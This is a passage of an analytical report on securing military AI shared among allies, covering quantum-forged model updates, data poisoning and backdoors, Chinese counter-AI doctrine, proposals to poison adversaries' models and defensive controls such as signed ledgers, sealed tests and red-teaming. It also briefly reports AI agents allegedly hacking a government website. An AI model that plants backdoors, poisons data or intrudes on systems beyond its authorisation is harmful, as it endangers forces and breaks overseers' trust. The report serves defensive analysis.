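Suppliers may take longer still. The June order also directs procurement officials to propose a rule requiring contractors to use approved encryption by the end of 2030. It is not yet clear whether the rule will cover a 50-person company four contracts removed from the government.

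In an alliance, *y* depends on the slowest partner. Australia's guidance recommends stopping use of the vulnerable methods by the end of 2030, while Britain aims to finish its highest-priority migrations by 2031 and the rest by 2035. If A and B are ready in 2030 and C in 2035, anything A sends directly to C before 2035 needs either the old encryption or some special arrangement. Equipment that supports both methods may also fall back to the old one without its users knowing, so A's officers could wrongly believe that they had sent the submarine recordings safely.

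The Brussels Times reports that NATO's members approved a quantum technology roadmap on 30 July 2026 and that the alliance released a summary on 29 September. The roadmap covers computing, communication and sensing. It includes a pilot project, Quantum Zero Beacon, to demonstrate quantum-resistant communications between NATO's headquarters in Brussels and its military headquarters in Mons by the last quarter of 2027, according to *NATO’s Quantum Deadline Starts Before Q-Day*. Allied Command Operations, which is based in Mons, runs Maven.

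Success would be useful, but it would cover only one connection between two well-funded headquarters in the same country. Researchers did something similar in an earlier NATO project, in which groups in Malta, Slovakia, Spain and the United States used post-quantum cryptography to communicate with each other and with the Brussels headquarters. Replacing the encryption in 32 countries' networks and in their suppliers' equipment is harder.

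### Forged signatures and model updates

A code-breaking machine could also let an enemy install its own model on an ally's drones. Before B sends out an update, software reduces the file to a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. B uses a secret key to turn the fingerprint into a digital signature. The drone carries a matching public key, which can check the signature but not make one, and refuses the update if the check fails.

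Many signatures depend on the same mathematics as the key exchange. According to Babbush and colleagues, elliptic-curve cryptography protects updates to software and firmware, the built-in software that controls hardware. With a large enough quantum computer, an enemy could work out B's secret key from the public one, put a backdoor into a copy of the model and sign it as B. Every drone that trusted the key would accept the file. The enemy would not have to poison training data or bribe C's contractor, but it would still need a way to deliver the file, perhaps through a partner's network.

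According to Biometric Update, GAO warns that such a machine could also forge the certificates computers use to identify each other, and let an attacker pose as a user with special privileges. If that user ran the hub for a 32-member alliance, the attacker could send the update to every member.

The NSA calls this danger "Trust Now, Forge Later". Unlike harvesting, forgery cannot begin until the machine exists, so allies who have replaced their keys by then are safe from forged updates. This is a reasonable argument for giving signatures the later American deadline, but it doesn't cover devices whose keys cannot be replaced. Suppose a manufacturer builds a drone in 2028 with the public key in a chip that nobody can rewrite, and C flies it until 2045. If the machine arrives in 2041, the drone will accept forged updates for its last four years.

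A slow machine would be enough for this. At ten days per key, reading an archive of 10,000 connections would be tedious, but B might use one signing key for years, and the enemy would have to break it only once.

Forged signatures could also mislead the allies about where an image came from. If the allies digitally sign each frame to record which camera took it, an enemy who later recovers the camera's signing key could produce false frames with an old date and a valid signature. The allies could expose the fraud only if they had kept an independent list of the genuine frames.

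Hackers can already misuse digital signatures without a quantum computer. In 2023 a group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read email at the US State and Commerce departments. Post-quantum signatures would not have prevented this, because the hackers had the key. Such signatures also would not protect A and B from C's contractor, who could put a backdoor into the model and sign it with a genuine key.

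## Which threat routes analysts stress, and how strong the evidence is

Besides supplying a backdoored model with a genuine signature, an enemy could harm the three partners by stealing C's password, bribing one of B's engineers, putting out inflatable tanks as decoys or bombing the data centre. No alliance can guard equally well against all of these, so it has to know which ones analysts take most seriously and whether anyone has seen them happen. With few incidents to count, analysts rely mostly on scenarios, workshops and the writings of Chinese officers.

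### Chinese counter-AI warfare

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has practised deceiving AI in an exercise between its own troops. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025), a Defense One article, describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. One side, Blue, fired on what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting had identified as Red's artillery. Many of those guns were decoys, and Red's commander had also set up what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's guns revealed their positions by firing, and Red had destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units by the time the umpires stopped the exercise.

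The PLA calls this kind of fighting "counter-AI warfare". Its targets are data, algorithms and computing power, and PLA writers recommend attacking all three at once. Attacks on data include both poisoning and disguise. In the invented alliance, an attacker could slip corrupted frames into the pool, or coat a launcher so that it looks like a lorry to cameras, radar and heat sensors. The methods also include imitating another vehicle's engine vibration. An attack on algorithms would exploit a weakness in the finished model, for instance to make it carry out a fruitless search. An attack on computing power could be "hard", such as a missile strike on B's data centre, or "soft", such as electromagnetic noise that keeps B's computers busy with false signals.

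The scheme appeared in May 2025 in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of China's Central Military Commission. The text is probably *Focusing on Counter-AI Operations in Intelligentized Warfare*, by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie, which *PLA Watch #5* (Morris, Gao and Wei, 2025) dates to 20 May. According to the summary in *PLA Watch #5*, Kang and Li expect rivals such as the United States to depend heavily on AI and propose disrupting those rivals' algorithms and decisions. Lyle Goldstein, an American specialist on China, said in the South China Morning Post's *How China's military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields* (2025) that the PLA was "moving swiftly in the direction of anti-AI tactics" and named the war in Ukraine as one of its wake-up calls.

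Chinese officers had discussed the underlying ideas for years. PLA Daily (2020) warned that algorithms built on big data remained vulnerable to poisoned data, and that breaking into enemy systems is normal in war. PLA Daily (2021) used the Normandy landings as an example. The Allies sent twice as many reconnaissance aircraft to the Calais area as to Normandy, and dropped twice the tonnage of bombs there. A computer that judged the landing site by those numbers alone would have given Calais two chances in three. The article predicted that this kind of deception would come to target machines as well as people.

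Both articles warn Chinese officers about the risks of their own reliance on data and AI. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found the same worry among about 370 military theory articles that PLA Daily published in 2023, 132 of which discussed military AI. Some writers feared that an enemy would contaminate training data, and others noted that reconnaissance data is hard to check when an enemy has mixed in fakes. Morris and colleagues report that PLA units also struggle with incompatible systems and with commanders who lack the skills to use data.

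Newspaper articles and research papers show what officers are thinking about, which may differ from what their commanders have ordered. Most evidence of actual practice concerns decoys. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, and a Chinese company advertises inflatable, full-scale radar vehicles with moving parts. In a 2024 study, PLA researchers listed data pollution and backdoors among the soft methods. Singer and Graham write that troops are learning to feed poisoned data into an opponent's pipeline, but none of the exercises they describe involves a poisoned model.

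### Proposals to poison China's models

American and Taiwanese writers have recommended using the same methods against China. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, urges the United States to secretly poison its adversaries' models before they reach the battlefield. Conti was giving his own views, and the institute, which is part of the US Military Academy at West Point, does not endorse the posts it publishes.

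Conti bases his legal argument on Title 50 of the US Code, which covers covert action and requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. He accepts that the law of armed conflict does not bind these operations in peacetime, but he thinks planners should follow its principles anyway. For example, they could poison a model that identifies military vehicles and leave civilian systems alone.

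Conti thinks recruiting an engineer inside the rival's programme is the method most likely to succeed, but also the hardest and riskiest. He insists that getting people into such positions "is not hypothetical". His evidence is that China produces more AI specialists than any other country, and that over 90% of Chinese doctoral students in AI who come to the United States stay there. These figures show where people work but include no example of sabotage. His precedent is the sabotage of codes in the Second World War. He cites no poisoned military model, though he would have every reason to if he knew of one he could discuss in public.

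Conti says poisoning would make a model more likely to misidentify something but would not guarantee it, and an adversary might keep using the damaged system. He still sees a benefit in the doubt poisoning would create, because commanders who distrust their targeting software may return to slower human methods.

Conti also expects retaliation, and considers the United States particularly exposed because its military uses open-source, commercial and foreign data. If a poisoned system killed civilians, its owner could try to blame Washington. Conti doesn't discuss America's allies, but they would share these risks. If American agents poisoned a public dataset that Chinese developers use, an ally's engineers might download it too and bring the poison into the shared model.

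張's *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, an article on Chinese wargaming in a Taiwanese navy journal, similarly advises Taiwan's navy to develop ways to contaminate the data behind the PLA's AI and to lure that AI with false targets. Both proposals suggest that China is not alone in considering data poisoning, though neither is evidence that the United States or Taiwan has carried out such an attack.

### What workshops and scenarios can show

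Western studies of allied vulnerabilities cover a wider range of attacks. Kunertova lists stolen model parameters, poisoned training data, blinded or deceived sensors, disabled data relays, and physical damage to data centres, cables, satellites and drones. Her study drew on scenario exercises and a survey of technology trends, as well as the interviews and the closed workshop.

At the workshop, participants imagined a mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region and ranked NATO's possible responses by how much each might escalate the conflict. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They rejected setting off a nuclear explosion over NATO territory to produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics.

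The ranking concerns how NATO might fight an enemy's AI, so it is only indirect evidence about attacks on NATO's own AI. It still helps explain why Kunertova stresses control of the electromagnetic spectrum. Commanders could use jamming early in a crisis, and it already shapes the fighting in Ukraine. The nuclear option belongs to one of her less likely scenarios, in which NATO's AI provokes an adversary into using a nuclear weapon.

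RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), published for the British Foreign Office, concentrates on what an attack would do to relations between states. The team used five scenarios to study attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure, and concluded that such attacks may favour the attacker over the defender. They also found that Britain's defence could lose credibility if adversaries and allies merely perceived its AI as vulnerable, even without an attack.

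Saltini suggests that attackers might have the advantage, partly because attacking an AI system often takes less expertise and money than designing and training one. Making a model more resistant to one kind of failure also often reduces its performance, and may accidentally make it less resistant to another kind.

Scenarios help analysts find consequences nobody has thought of, but they can't show how often to expect them. If all five of RAND Europe's scenarios involve a successful attack, that reflects the question the researchers asked.

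### Losing access to an ally's technology

A partner can also lose access to its AI without an enemy attack. War on the Rocks reports "kill switch" anxieties in Westminster, where some policymakers fear that Britain is becoming more dependent on an untrustworthy ally. The threat is to availability, since Washington or an American company could withhold technology that British forces had come to rely on. An accidental disruption at the supplier could have the same effect.

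How much damage this would do depends on where the model runs. If C sends its frames to a supplier's data centre for analysis, it loses the model as soon as the supplier closes the account, and might have only minutes to find a replacement. If C has a copy on its own computers, it might have months, because the copy keeps working and becomes less useful only gradually, as the enemy brings up new vehicles and no updates arrive.

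Britain has little leverage over the American companies that build the most advanced models. Even its official evaluators depend on trust and goodwill for permission to test them, so Britain could be relying on a model whose supplier knows more about its faults than Britain does. The sums involved are growing, and Britain's defence investment plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. France and other European countries are trying to depend less on American companies by building AI and cloud computing at home, even though those companies offer greater scale and capability.

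The evidence for a deliberate shutdown is thin. War on the Rocks describes worries in London but reports no case in which the United States has switched off a British military system. The loss of Starshield terminals in Ukraine shows how soldiers might experience such a disruption, but the people involved disagree about what caused the loss.

### Comparing the routes

The table grades each route by the strongest public evidence that attackers have used or could use it. "Documented" means someone has used the route against a defence organisation or its equipment, whether or not AI was involved. The last column shows what evidence is still missing.

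| Route | Grade | Strongest public evidence | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Shown in experiments and stated in doctrine | Researchers have planted backdoors in language and image models, and PLA researchers list the method | A case against a military model in service |
| Sensor deception | Documented | Jamming in Ukraine, and decoys that fooled AI-assisted targeting at Zhurihe | Proof that specially designed patterns work in battle |
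| Supplier compromise | Documented | An intruder stole aircraft and ship data from an Australian subcontractor | A supplier that delivered a poisoned model to an armed force |
| Network intrusion | Documented | Chinese hackers entered Dutch defence and US National Guard networks | An intruder who altered a military model or its training data |
| Insiders | Documented | Teixeira leaked classified documents | An insider who sabotaged a model, as Conti proposes |
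| Physical attack on computing | Stated in doctrine | The PLA's "hard-kill" strikes on data centres and links | A public account of how allied AI would perform after such a strike |
| Attacks on quantum models | Shown in experiments, but conjectured against defence systems | Tests on small circuits, mostly simulated | A quantum model in military use |

No one has publicly documented the poisoning of a military model in service. Such attacks could still have happened, because the owner of a poisoned model may not have noticed and would probably keep it secret after finding out. But secrecy isn't evidence that they have happened.

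The routes in the table also depend on each other. An enemy that wants to poison A's training data first has to reach it, probably through a supplier, a network or an insider. Attackers have used all three against defence organisations, although in the documented cases they only took information. If A had to choose, it would make sense to spend on securing these three routes before the more exotic ones, because that would stop both ordinary thieves and many would-be poisoners. Sensor deception is the main exception, since an enemy can paint its own launcher to fool a sensor without entering anyone's network.

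Attacks on quantum models rank last for now because they have no military target. Some of the PLA writers Takagi read expect quantum computers to have a role in war, arguing that only quantum computing could let AI learn within minutes or seconds, fast enough to keep up with a complex battle. That is a prediction about computing power. Singer and Graham do not mention attacks on quantum models in their account of counter-AI warfare.

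### The case for doubting many attacks

RAND researchers thought the academic literature exaggerated the danger of adversarial attacks on AI. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined whether an adversary could design attacks that make an algorithm overlook an object, such as a launcher in a camera's view, and use them against the US military outside a laboratory. Many attacks were not feasible because they required too much knowledge of the target model or offered no practical way to reach it.

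The researchers also found that what they call non-adversarial techniques, which don't depend on a special weakness in machine learning, are often cheaper, more practical and more effective ways for an adversary to hide things. Examples include netting and smoke. An enemy who can throw a net over a launcher has little reason to spend months designing a pattern to fool a model it has never seen. The Zhurihe exercise partly supports this view, because Red's commander beat AI-assisted targeting with decoys and imitation signatures, which armies used long before machine learning.

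Zhang and colleagues recommend combining different types of sensors to make such attacks harder still. Suppose a painted pattern makes A's camera model miss a launcher 80% of the time, while a heat sensor misses it 20% of the time and radar 30%. If the misses are independent, all three sensors miss it about 5% of the time. The benefit shrinks if one measure affects every sensor. A Chinese company markets camouflage that it says hides radar, infrared and visual signatures at once. If such camouflage raised each sensor's miss rate to 80%, all three would miss the launcher 51% of the time.

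The 2022 conclusion covers attacks that hide objects, but not models that report tanks that aren't there or chatbots that invent a nuclear cargo. The study came out less than two weeks after ChatGPT's public release, and armed forces have since adopted language models for intelligence and planning. An attacker can reach many of these models through a web page or a message, so the lack of a practical delivery route is a weaker reason to discount attacks on them than attacks on a drone's camera. The finding that an attacker could use 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size tested also weakens the case for discounting them.

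Attackers may also find it easier to get the knowledge they need. Anyone can download some of the models that Meta and Mistral publish, so an enemy could practise on its own copy of a model that an ally uses. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that a shortage of human experts has been the main limit on what cyber operations can achieve, and that AI will relieve it. This is a forecast about cyber attacks in general. If he is right, an intelligence service with a few specialists could attempt projects that used to need a large team.

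The scepticism of 2022 still seems well founded for detectors that look for vehicles in drone video. A painted pattern has the same practical problems as a painted trigger, and the allies may have replaced the model since the enemy last saw it.

### Malfunction, attack or a partner's fault

When a shared model fails, the allies may not know whether anyone attacked it. RAND Europe warns in its study that fragile models also fail on their own and investigators struggle to identify a culprit, and that this ambiguity creates opportunities for miscalculation and mistrust. Kunertova similarly argues that as systems gain more interacting parts, accidents become a normal result of running them and foreign interference gets harder to distinguish from a fault.

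Suppose the shared model makes 1,000 serious errors a year and attackers cause 10 of them. Suppose also that 80% of the errors caused by attackers look suspicious, perhaps because they all involve one type of launcher, and that 5% of the accidental errors do too. Investigators would then face about 58 suspicious errors, 8 caused by attackers and about 50 accidental. An officer who treated every suspicious error as an attack would be wrong about six times out of seven.

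A crisis changes both the odds that a suspicious error is an attack and the pressure to act. The enemy may attack more often, but the allies' forces also move into unfamiliar terrain, where errors not caused by an attack look stranger. If attackers caused 200 of the 1,000 errors and 20% of the other 800 looked suspicious, a suspicious error would be equally likely to be an attack or a fault. Officers might have little time to find out which. War on the Rocks cites reports from Gaza that officers spent only 20 seconds reviewing a target identified by an algorithm. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that military AI may shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and that an opaque recommendation can bias a commander towards acting.

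Investigators who correctly conclude that someone attacked the model may still blame the wrong party. RAND Europe expects this to become more likely as attack methods spread to non-state groups. The attacker could also be an AI agent, like those in the Hugging Face break-in. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister revealed that OpenAI's agents had reportedly hacked an Australian government website. An Australian investigator who traced such an intrusion to an American company's computers could easily have suspected a deliberate act by an ally.

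A mistake could be most dangerous where conventional and nuclear forces use the same communications. An adversary might attack a network to disrupt the AI that guides drones, without knowing that the network also carries nuclear orders. The country under attack could conclude that the attack was meant to disable its nuclear forces. RAND Europe treats this as a route to accidental escalation, and the PLA's interest in striking data centres and links makes it relevant to China. SIPRI argues that AI outside nuclear weapon systems can also affect the risk of nuclear escalation.

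Within the alliance, C is likely to attract suspicion first because its security is weakest. Suppose the model starts missing launchers in snow after C joins. A might suspect C's labeller of working for the enemy, when in fact the model had learned a false connection because C photographed most of its launchers in snow. If A reacts by withholding its frames, the model gets worse for everyone, and B, which needs those frames, may resent A more than C. The alliance is then divided, which helps the enemy even though the enemy did nothing to cause it.

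An enemy could also produce this result without poisoning the shared model, by falsely claiming that it had. It might announce on television that its agents had done so two years earlier. The allies could not disprove this, since no practical test can guarantee that a model has no backdoor. Some commanders would probably insist that people check every detection. At ten minutes each, 200 detections a day would take more than 33 hours of analysts' time. This is close to the hesitation that Conti hopes to cause in an adversary's headquarters.

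RAND recommends that governments share more information with allies about incidents and the difficulty of attributing them, and review serious cases afterwards. The advice is sensible, but C may be reluctant to follow it. If C reports that its contractor mislabelled 500 launchers, A may cut its access to the pool. If C says nothing, its partners may never discover the errors, or A may mistake them for an enemy attack. C will be more willing to report if the partners have agreed in advance not to cut its access for reporting honestly.

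## Controls that let allies share with less risk

An agreement not to punish honest reports is of little use if nobody can trace the mistake. When C admits that its contractor mislabelled 500 launchers, B's engineers need to know which frames the contractor handled, which versions of the model were trained on them and which drones carry those versions. Suppose C sends B a new dataset of 5,000 frames filmed over snow and, a month later, an update to the shared model. The allies can check both at several points before accepting them, though no check catches every problem.

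### A dataset arrives from C

C first records each frame's provenance, which includes the camera, the time, the labeller and any later change. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the NSA and five other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies recommend keeping such records in a signed ledger that people can add to but not edit. Even a permanent crop or resize should get its own entry.

A ledger of this kind relies on cryptographic hashes, the same file fingerprints that digital signatures use. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

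*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*),

where *H* is the program that calculates fingerprints. If someone rewrites entry 40, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. As long as A, B and C each keep a copy of the latest fingerprint, none of them can secretly rewrite the history.

Detailed records reveal where C's drones flew and when. C could keep the full record at home and send only its cryptographic fingerprint. If investigators later asked for the record, they could use the fingerprint to check whether C had changed it. Until then, though, B could not use the record to pick out suspicious frames.

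C then signs the fingerprint of the whole dataset with its secret key, ideally using a quantum-resistant signature, and B checks the signature. Whether this exposes tampering depends on when the tampering happened.

| What happens to the frames | B's check of the signature |
|---|---|
| A labeller changes labels before C signs | Passes |
| An intruder changes the file on its way to B | Fails |
| An intruder changes it in B's storage | Fails, if B checks again before training |
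| An enemy signs altered frames with C's stolen key | Passes |

The first row shows the main limit of provenance controls. A bribed labeller could mark 300 launchers as lorries on Monday, and an officer in C with no reason to doubt the batch could sign it on Tuesday. On Wednesday, B would find that the fingerprint matches and the signature is valid, and would add the frames to the pool. The signature shows that the frames came from C and that nobody has changed them since Tuesday, but not whether the labels were correct when the officer signed them.

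Some public datasets are lists of web addresses for pictures. When the owner of a site lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures there. NSA and its partners estimate that an attacker could often buy enough expired names to poison such a dataset for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. Hashes, which act as digital fingerprints, stop this attack if whoever compiled the list hashed each picture at the time and users discard any picture that no longer matches. Hashes don't stop someone who edits Wikipedia just before one of its twice-monthly snapshots, because the first hash is taken after the false edit.

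Signatures are more useful after the fraud is discovered. The agencies recommend that whoever changes the data sign the change. If the bribed labeller signed 1,200 of the 5,000 frames, B can set those aside, at least until somebody has checked them, and keep the other 3,800.

### Labels, gateways and compartments

Before the frames can leave C's secret network, they need a classification label that software can read and that states who may see them, such as "Secret, releasable to A and B". Someone has to bind the label to the frame, usually by digitally signing the two together, or an intruder could replace it with a more permissive one. NATO's STANAG 4774 covers the wording of labels, and STANAG 4778 covers binding them to data. The officer who chose the label may still have made a mistake, which the software cannot detect.

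Labels become more restrictive as allies combine data. If one dataset is releasable to A and B and another to B and C, only B may see both. Suppose a NATO model learns from ten datasets, each closed to two of the 32 members, chosen at random. If the model inherits all these restrictions, a given member has a (30/32)¹⁰, or 52%, chance of being allowed to use it, so only about 17 members could use it. NSA and its partners advise that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. This rule is cautious, but it could keep a warning from the soldiers who need it.

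A cross-domain gateway is a guarded link between networks with different classifications. It reads each file's label, checks that the file type is permitted, and blocks the file or lets it through. Some gateways also rebuild each picture to remove anything hidden in the file. Rebuilding changes the fingerprint, so C's signature no longer matches. The gateway has to sign the new version, which means B has to trust the gateway as well as C.

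The gateway cannot detect that a correctly formatted picture of a launcher has the wrong label, or that a model marked "unclassified" has memorised part of a secret report. A human reviewer might, but checking C's dataset at 30 seconds a frame would take 42 hours. The Pentagon hopes AI can speed up this kind of work. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a memo that attributes "dysfunction" to outdated classification procedures. An AI that assigns labels could repeat one mistake across thousands of files, and an enemy who could influence it would find it easier to get secrets released that way than by bribing an officer.

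Inside B's data centre, least-privilege access gives each person and program only the permissions they need. C's account can add frames but can't read A's or delete anything, and the training program can read the pool but can't connect to the internet. Staheli likewise recommends running AI agents in isolation, with access only to the tools and data their task requires. Compartments apply the same principle to whole sections of the network.

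These limits would not have stopped the bribed labeller, whose job was to label frames. They can also make poisoned data harder to detect. A labeller who sees 200 frames may notice two launchers with yellow triangles and not suspect anything, whereas someone with access to the whole pool might find hundreds. The allies therefore need at least a few inspectors who can look across compartments, but that access makes the inspectors attractive targets for spies.

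### A model update arrives

A month later, C sends its update. B checks the signature and then opens the file on an isolated machine, because some model file formats can carry code that runs when the model loads. Staheli reports that Hugging Face and a security company, Protect AI, found potentially malicious code from accounts whose names resembled those of well-known AI companies. She recommends treating models as software components and scanning them. A scanner may find hidden code, but not a backdoor that consists only of ordinary parameters.

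B also asks for an inventory listing the model C started from, its exact version, the training datasets and the software packages. If a package proves faulty, the allies can quickly find every model that lists it, instead of asking 32 defence ministries to search their records. The inventory doesn't reveal undiscovered faults, and C's contractor may leave something out. A thief could also use it to learn which old components the allies still use. B might therefore keep the full list and tell A only whether a particular component is on it.

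### Tests the supplier has not seen

Each ally should then run the update on its own sealed test set, a collection of images that its partners never see, so that C's contractor cannot tune the model to pass. The set must be large enough to distinguish a real decline from chance. Suppose the current model finds 92% of launchers and the update finds 85%. With 400 launcher images, chance alone would typically move the score by about 1.4 percentage points, so the 7-point drop would be clear. With 50, chance would typically move it by 3.8 points, and A might dismiss the drop as bad luck.

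Like any ordinary test, a sealed set can miss a backdoor. It also becomes less secret with use, because a contractor who submits 100 slightly different models and gets an exact score for each can learn which changes raise the score. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" and limiting the number of attempts would slow this down, but would also make it harder for honest engineers to fix a rejected model. A small ally also gives up scarce training images to build the set.

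If every country can veto an update, good updates will also be blocked. If each test wrongly rejects a sound model 5% of the time, at least one of 32 allies will reject it 81% of the time, by the same arithmetic used earlier for breaches. A large alliance would have to require several rejections to block an update, or treat a single rejection as a reason to investigate. It could also avoid repeating tests through "reciprocity", the reuse of security assessments across systems, which the Pentagon's chief information officer promotes. This saves time, but if the first assessor missed a fault, everyone who relies on the assessment will miss it too.

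In joint red-teaming, specialists from several countries attack the model, for example by pasting shapes onto launchers, hiding instructions in documents or trying to extract training data. This can find faults that ordinary test images would never reveal, and AI agents let the specialists try many more attacks than they could by hand. But they may not think to try a backdoor's trigger, such as a yellow triangle, and some backdoors provably cannot be found by any practical test. The exercise also takes experts away from other work and shows each partner where the others' equipment is weak.

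A and B could also train a separate model without C's data and compare its answers with the update's. NSA and its partners recommend combining several distinct models, since poisoning may affect only some of them. But the three independent models in the earlier example, each wrong 10% of the time, would all agree on "lorry" or "tank" only 73% of the time. With 1,000 vehicles a day, officers would have to settle 270 disagreements daily or leave them to a majority vote. The allies would also have to pay for three models, and a shared source of poisoned data could still give all three the same fault.

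Major General Paul Lynch, a British officer who is NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, called for one common AI model and interface for national and commercial partners, according to Military Times' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026). A common interface alone would give the allies most of what they need to work together, because one country's system could read another's results. Sharing one model as well would add the convenience of a single answer, but the allies would lose a second model's answer that might reveal when the first is corrupted.

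### After the model is in use

Once the update is on drones, the allies can keep comparing its detections with what crews later find. NSA and its partners suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a slow decline in performance is more likely to come from data drift, meaning that the world has gradually become different from the training data, and an abrupt one from tampering. By this rule, a model whose detection rate for launchers falls by half a percentage point each month probably needs newer images, and one whose rate falls by 20 points overnight needs an investigation.

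The rule is sensible for deciding where to look first, but it is a poor basis for accusing anyone. The first heavy snow can cause an abrupt drop without any attack, and a patient attacker can poison the data a little at a time. A backdoor that the enemy saves for one important day produces no trend. Monitoring also requires crews to report what the model missed, and a country may not want its allies to know how often that happens.

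When the allies find a fault, they can roll back to an earlier model, but they need to know when the fault began. If the poison entered with version 5 and someone discovers it in version 8, versions 6 and 7 are suspect as well. With a new version every three months, the allies would have to go back to version 4, which came out a year before version 8 and was not trained on vehicles the enemy has introduced since.

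An enemy could also exploit rollback by sending a drone a genuine old version with a known weakness, because its signature would still be valid. Drones should therefore refuse older versions unless they also receive a fresh signed order. Requiring two countries to sign that order would make it harder to forge but could delay a rollback during a battle.

If no trustworthy version remains, the forces have to work without AI. Doing so limits the damage from faults that all the other controls missed, although it doesn't detect them. But it is expensive to prepare for. If analysts had to take over the 100,000 video streams that Ukraine's detection system handles each month, and each stream lasted 20 minutes, the work would take about 200 people, each watching for 160 hours a month. They would also need regular practice, which they won't get if the software does the job every day.

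At NATO's annual cyber defence conference on 18 November 2026, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, the alliance's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation, called for realistic exercises in keeping operations going and spoke of the need to withstand disruption to AI-enabled capabilities, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026). The conference concentrated on keeping digital systems "fully operational when needed most" (NATO, 2026). Both aims are worthwhile, but an exercise in which engineers restore the system within an hour won't show whether officers could manage without it for a week.

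### Advice and binding rules

The joint guidance on AI data security, published in May 2025, is advisory. NSA "encouraged" its intended readers, including defence contractors and the owners of national security systems, to adopt it. The agencies acknowledge that filtering poisoned data out of web-scale collections is a best-effort task for which nobody can yet prescribe precise methods. They also suggest requiring certificates from suppliers, but a supplier can certify only that its data is free of known compromises.

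Two of the recommendations look weaker given other research. The agencies suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data, so that the model "forgets" it, but in the later 250-document study, extra clean text did not dilute the poison. The agencies also recommend secure multi-party computation for federated learning. Secure aggregation, one form of this, prevents B from inspecting C's updates.

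American law goes further than the guidance. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence policy act, gave the Pentagon 180 days from 18 December 2025 to adopt a security policy for all its AI. The policy must address threats including model tampering, prompt injection, model extraction and supply-chain attacks. The section also required a review of current practice by 31 August 2026. Three weeks before that deadline, the review was still outstanding, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The section does not require the Pentagon to publish the policy or the review, so allies may not learn what either contains.

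A companion provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), orders the Pentagon to write a security framework that covers data poisoning, tampering, theft and insider threats. The Pentagon must eventually impose the framework on contractors, but has to weigh the security benefits against slower AI development. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that contractors' duties depend on the Pentagon first writing the framework and then adding it to its procurement rules and to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its scheme for checking contractors' security.

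That scheme is under revision. Harper (2026) calls it controversial in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, which covers contractors' feedback on the planned changes. According to Verna, in *The CMMC Phase II Suspension*, the Pentagon has suspended a requirement for outside assessors to certify contractors, which was due to take effect on 10 November 2026, but contractors must still assess themselves. Verna works for Akamai, which sells security products to these contractors. Section 1513 would in any case apply only to firms that have an agreement with the Pentagon. The company that C's government pays to label images has no such agreement, so C would have to write similar duties into its own contract.

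Since 8 September 2026, a more specific rule has required the Pentagon's software teams to keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* explains. The teams may not enter non-public information into generative AI tools outside the department's own systems, and approved suppliers must guarantee that they won't use government data to train outside models. The record is a component inventory, but it concerns AI that helps to write software, so B would not learn from this rule alone what went into C's vehicle detector.

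Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to write the 2025 advice. The British Ministry of Defence also has a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, whose first part is mandatory for the ministry's own teams, but the directive does not bind Britain's allies. NATO has hundreds of standardisation agreements, including on air defence and data formats, but Lynch said in May 2026 that members still share commercial intelligence data through "exceptions and workarounds". Military Times reported that he listed classification guides and rules on releasing data among the things NATO lacks. C may therefore follow every rule that binds it and still send B a dataset that would not meet B's rules.

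### Wider sharing or tighter compartments?

NATO's leaders disagree more about who should be allowed to see what than about the technology. "The bottleneck is often not technology, but permission", Ellermann-Kingombe said at a NATO conference in Izmir, Turkey, in November 2026. Major General Rainer Beeck, one of the alliance's senior cyberspace commanders, said it was hard to choose a classification for each kind of data and added that "the problem is the trust". Both remarks appear in The Times of Israel's *Integrating AI into defense, states seek delicate balance between armies and industry*.

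Speed is the main reason to share more. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's military transformation, warned on 25 November that slowing everything down would certainly lose the war, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Adevărul's Romanian report *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament* quotes him as saying that the alliance has the technology it needs but cannot yet share classified data on a large scale. Beeck expects the large powers to get the data they need if war starts, but he warned that by then it would be "too late to organize". Wider access would also help with security, because B can't check the labels on frames it isn't allowed to see.

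The United States is already moving toward wider data sharing within its own forces. A Pentagon strategy memo gives its chief AI office the authority to order the release of departmental data to cleared users, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In May 2026 the department also announced agreements to put systems from eight AI companies on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Both steps bring more people and suppliers close to data that an ally may have contributed, though neither gives allies any access.

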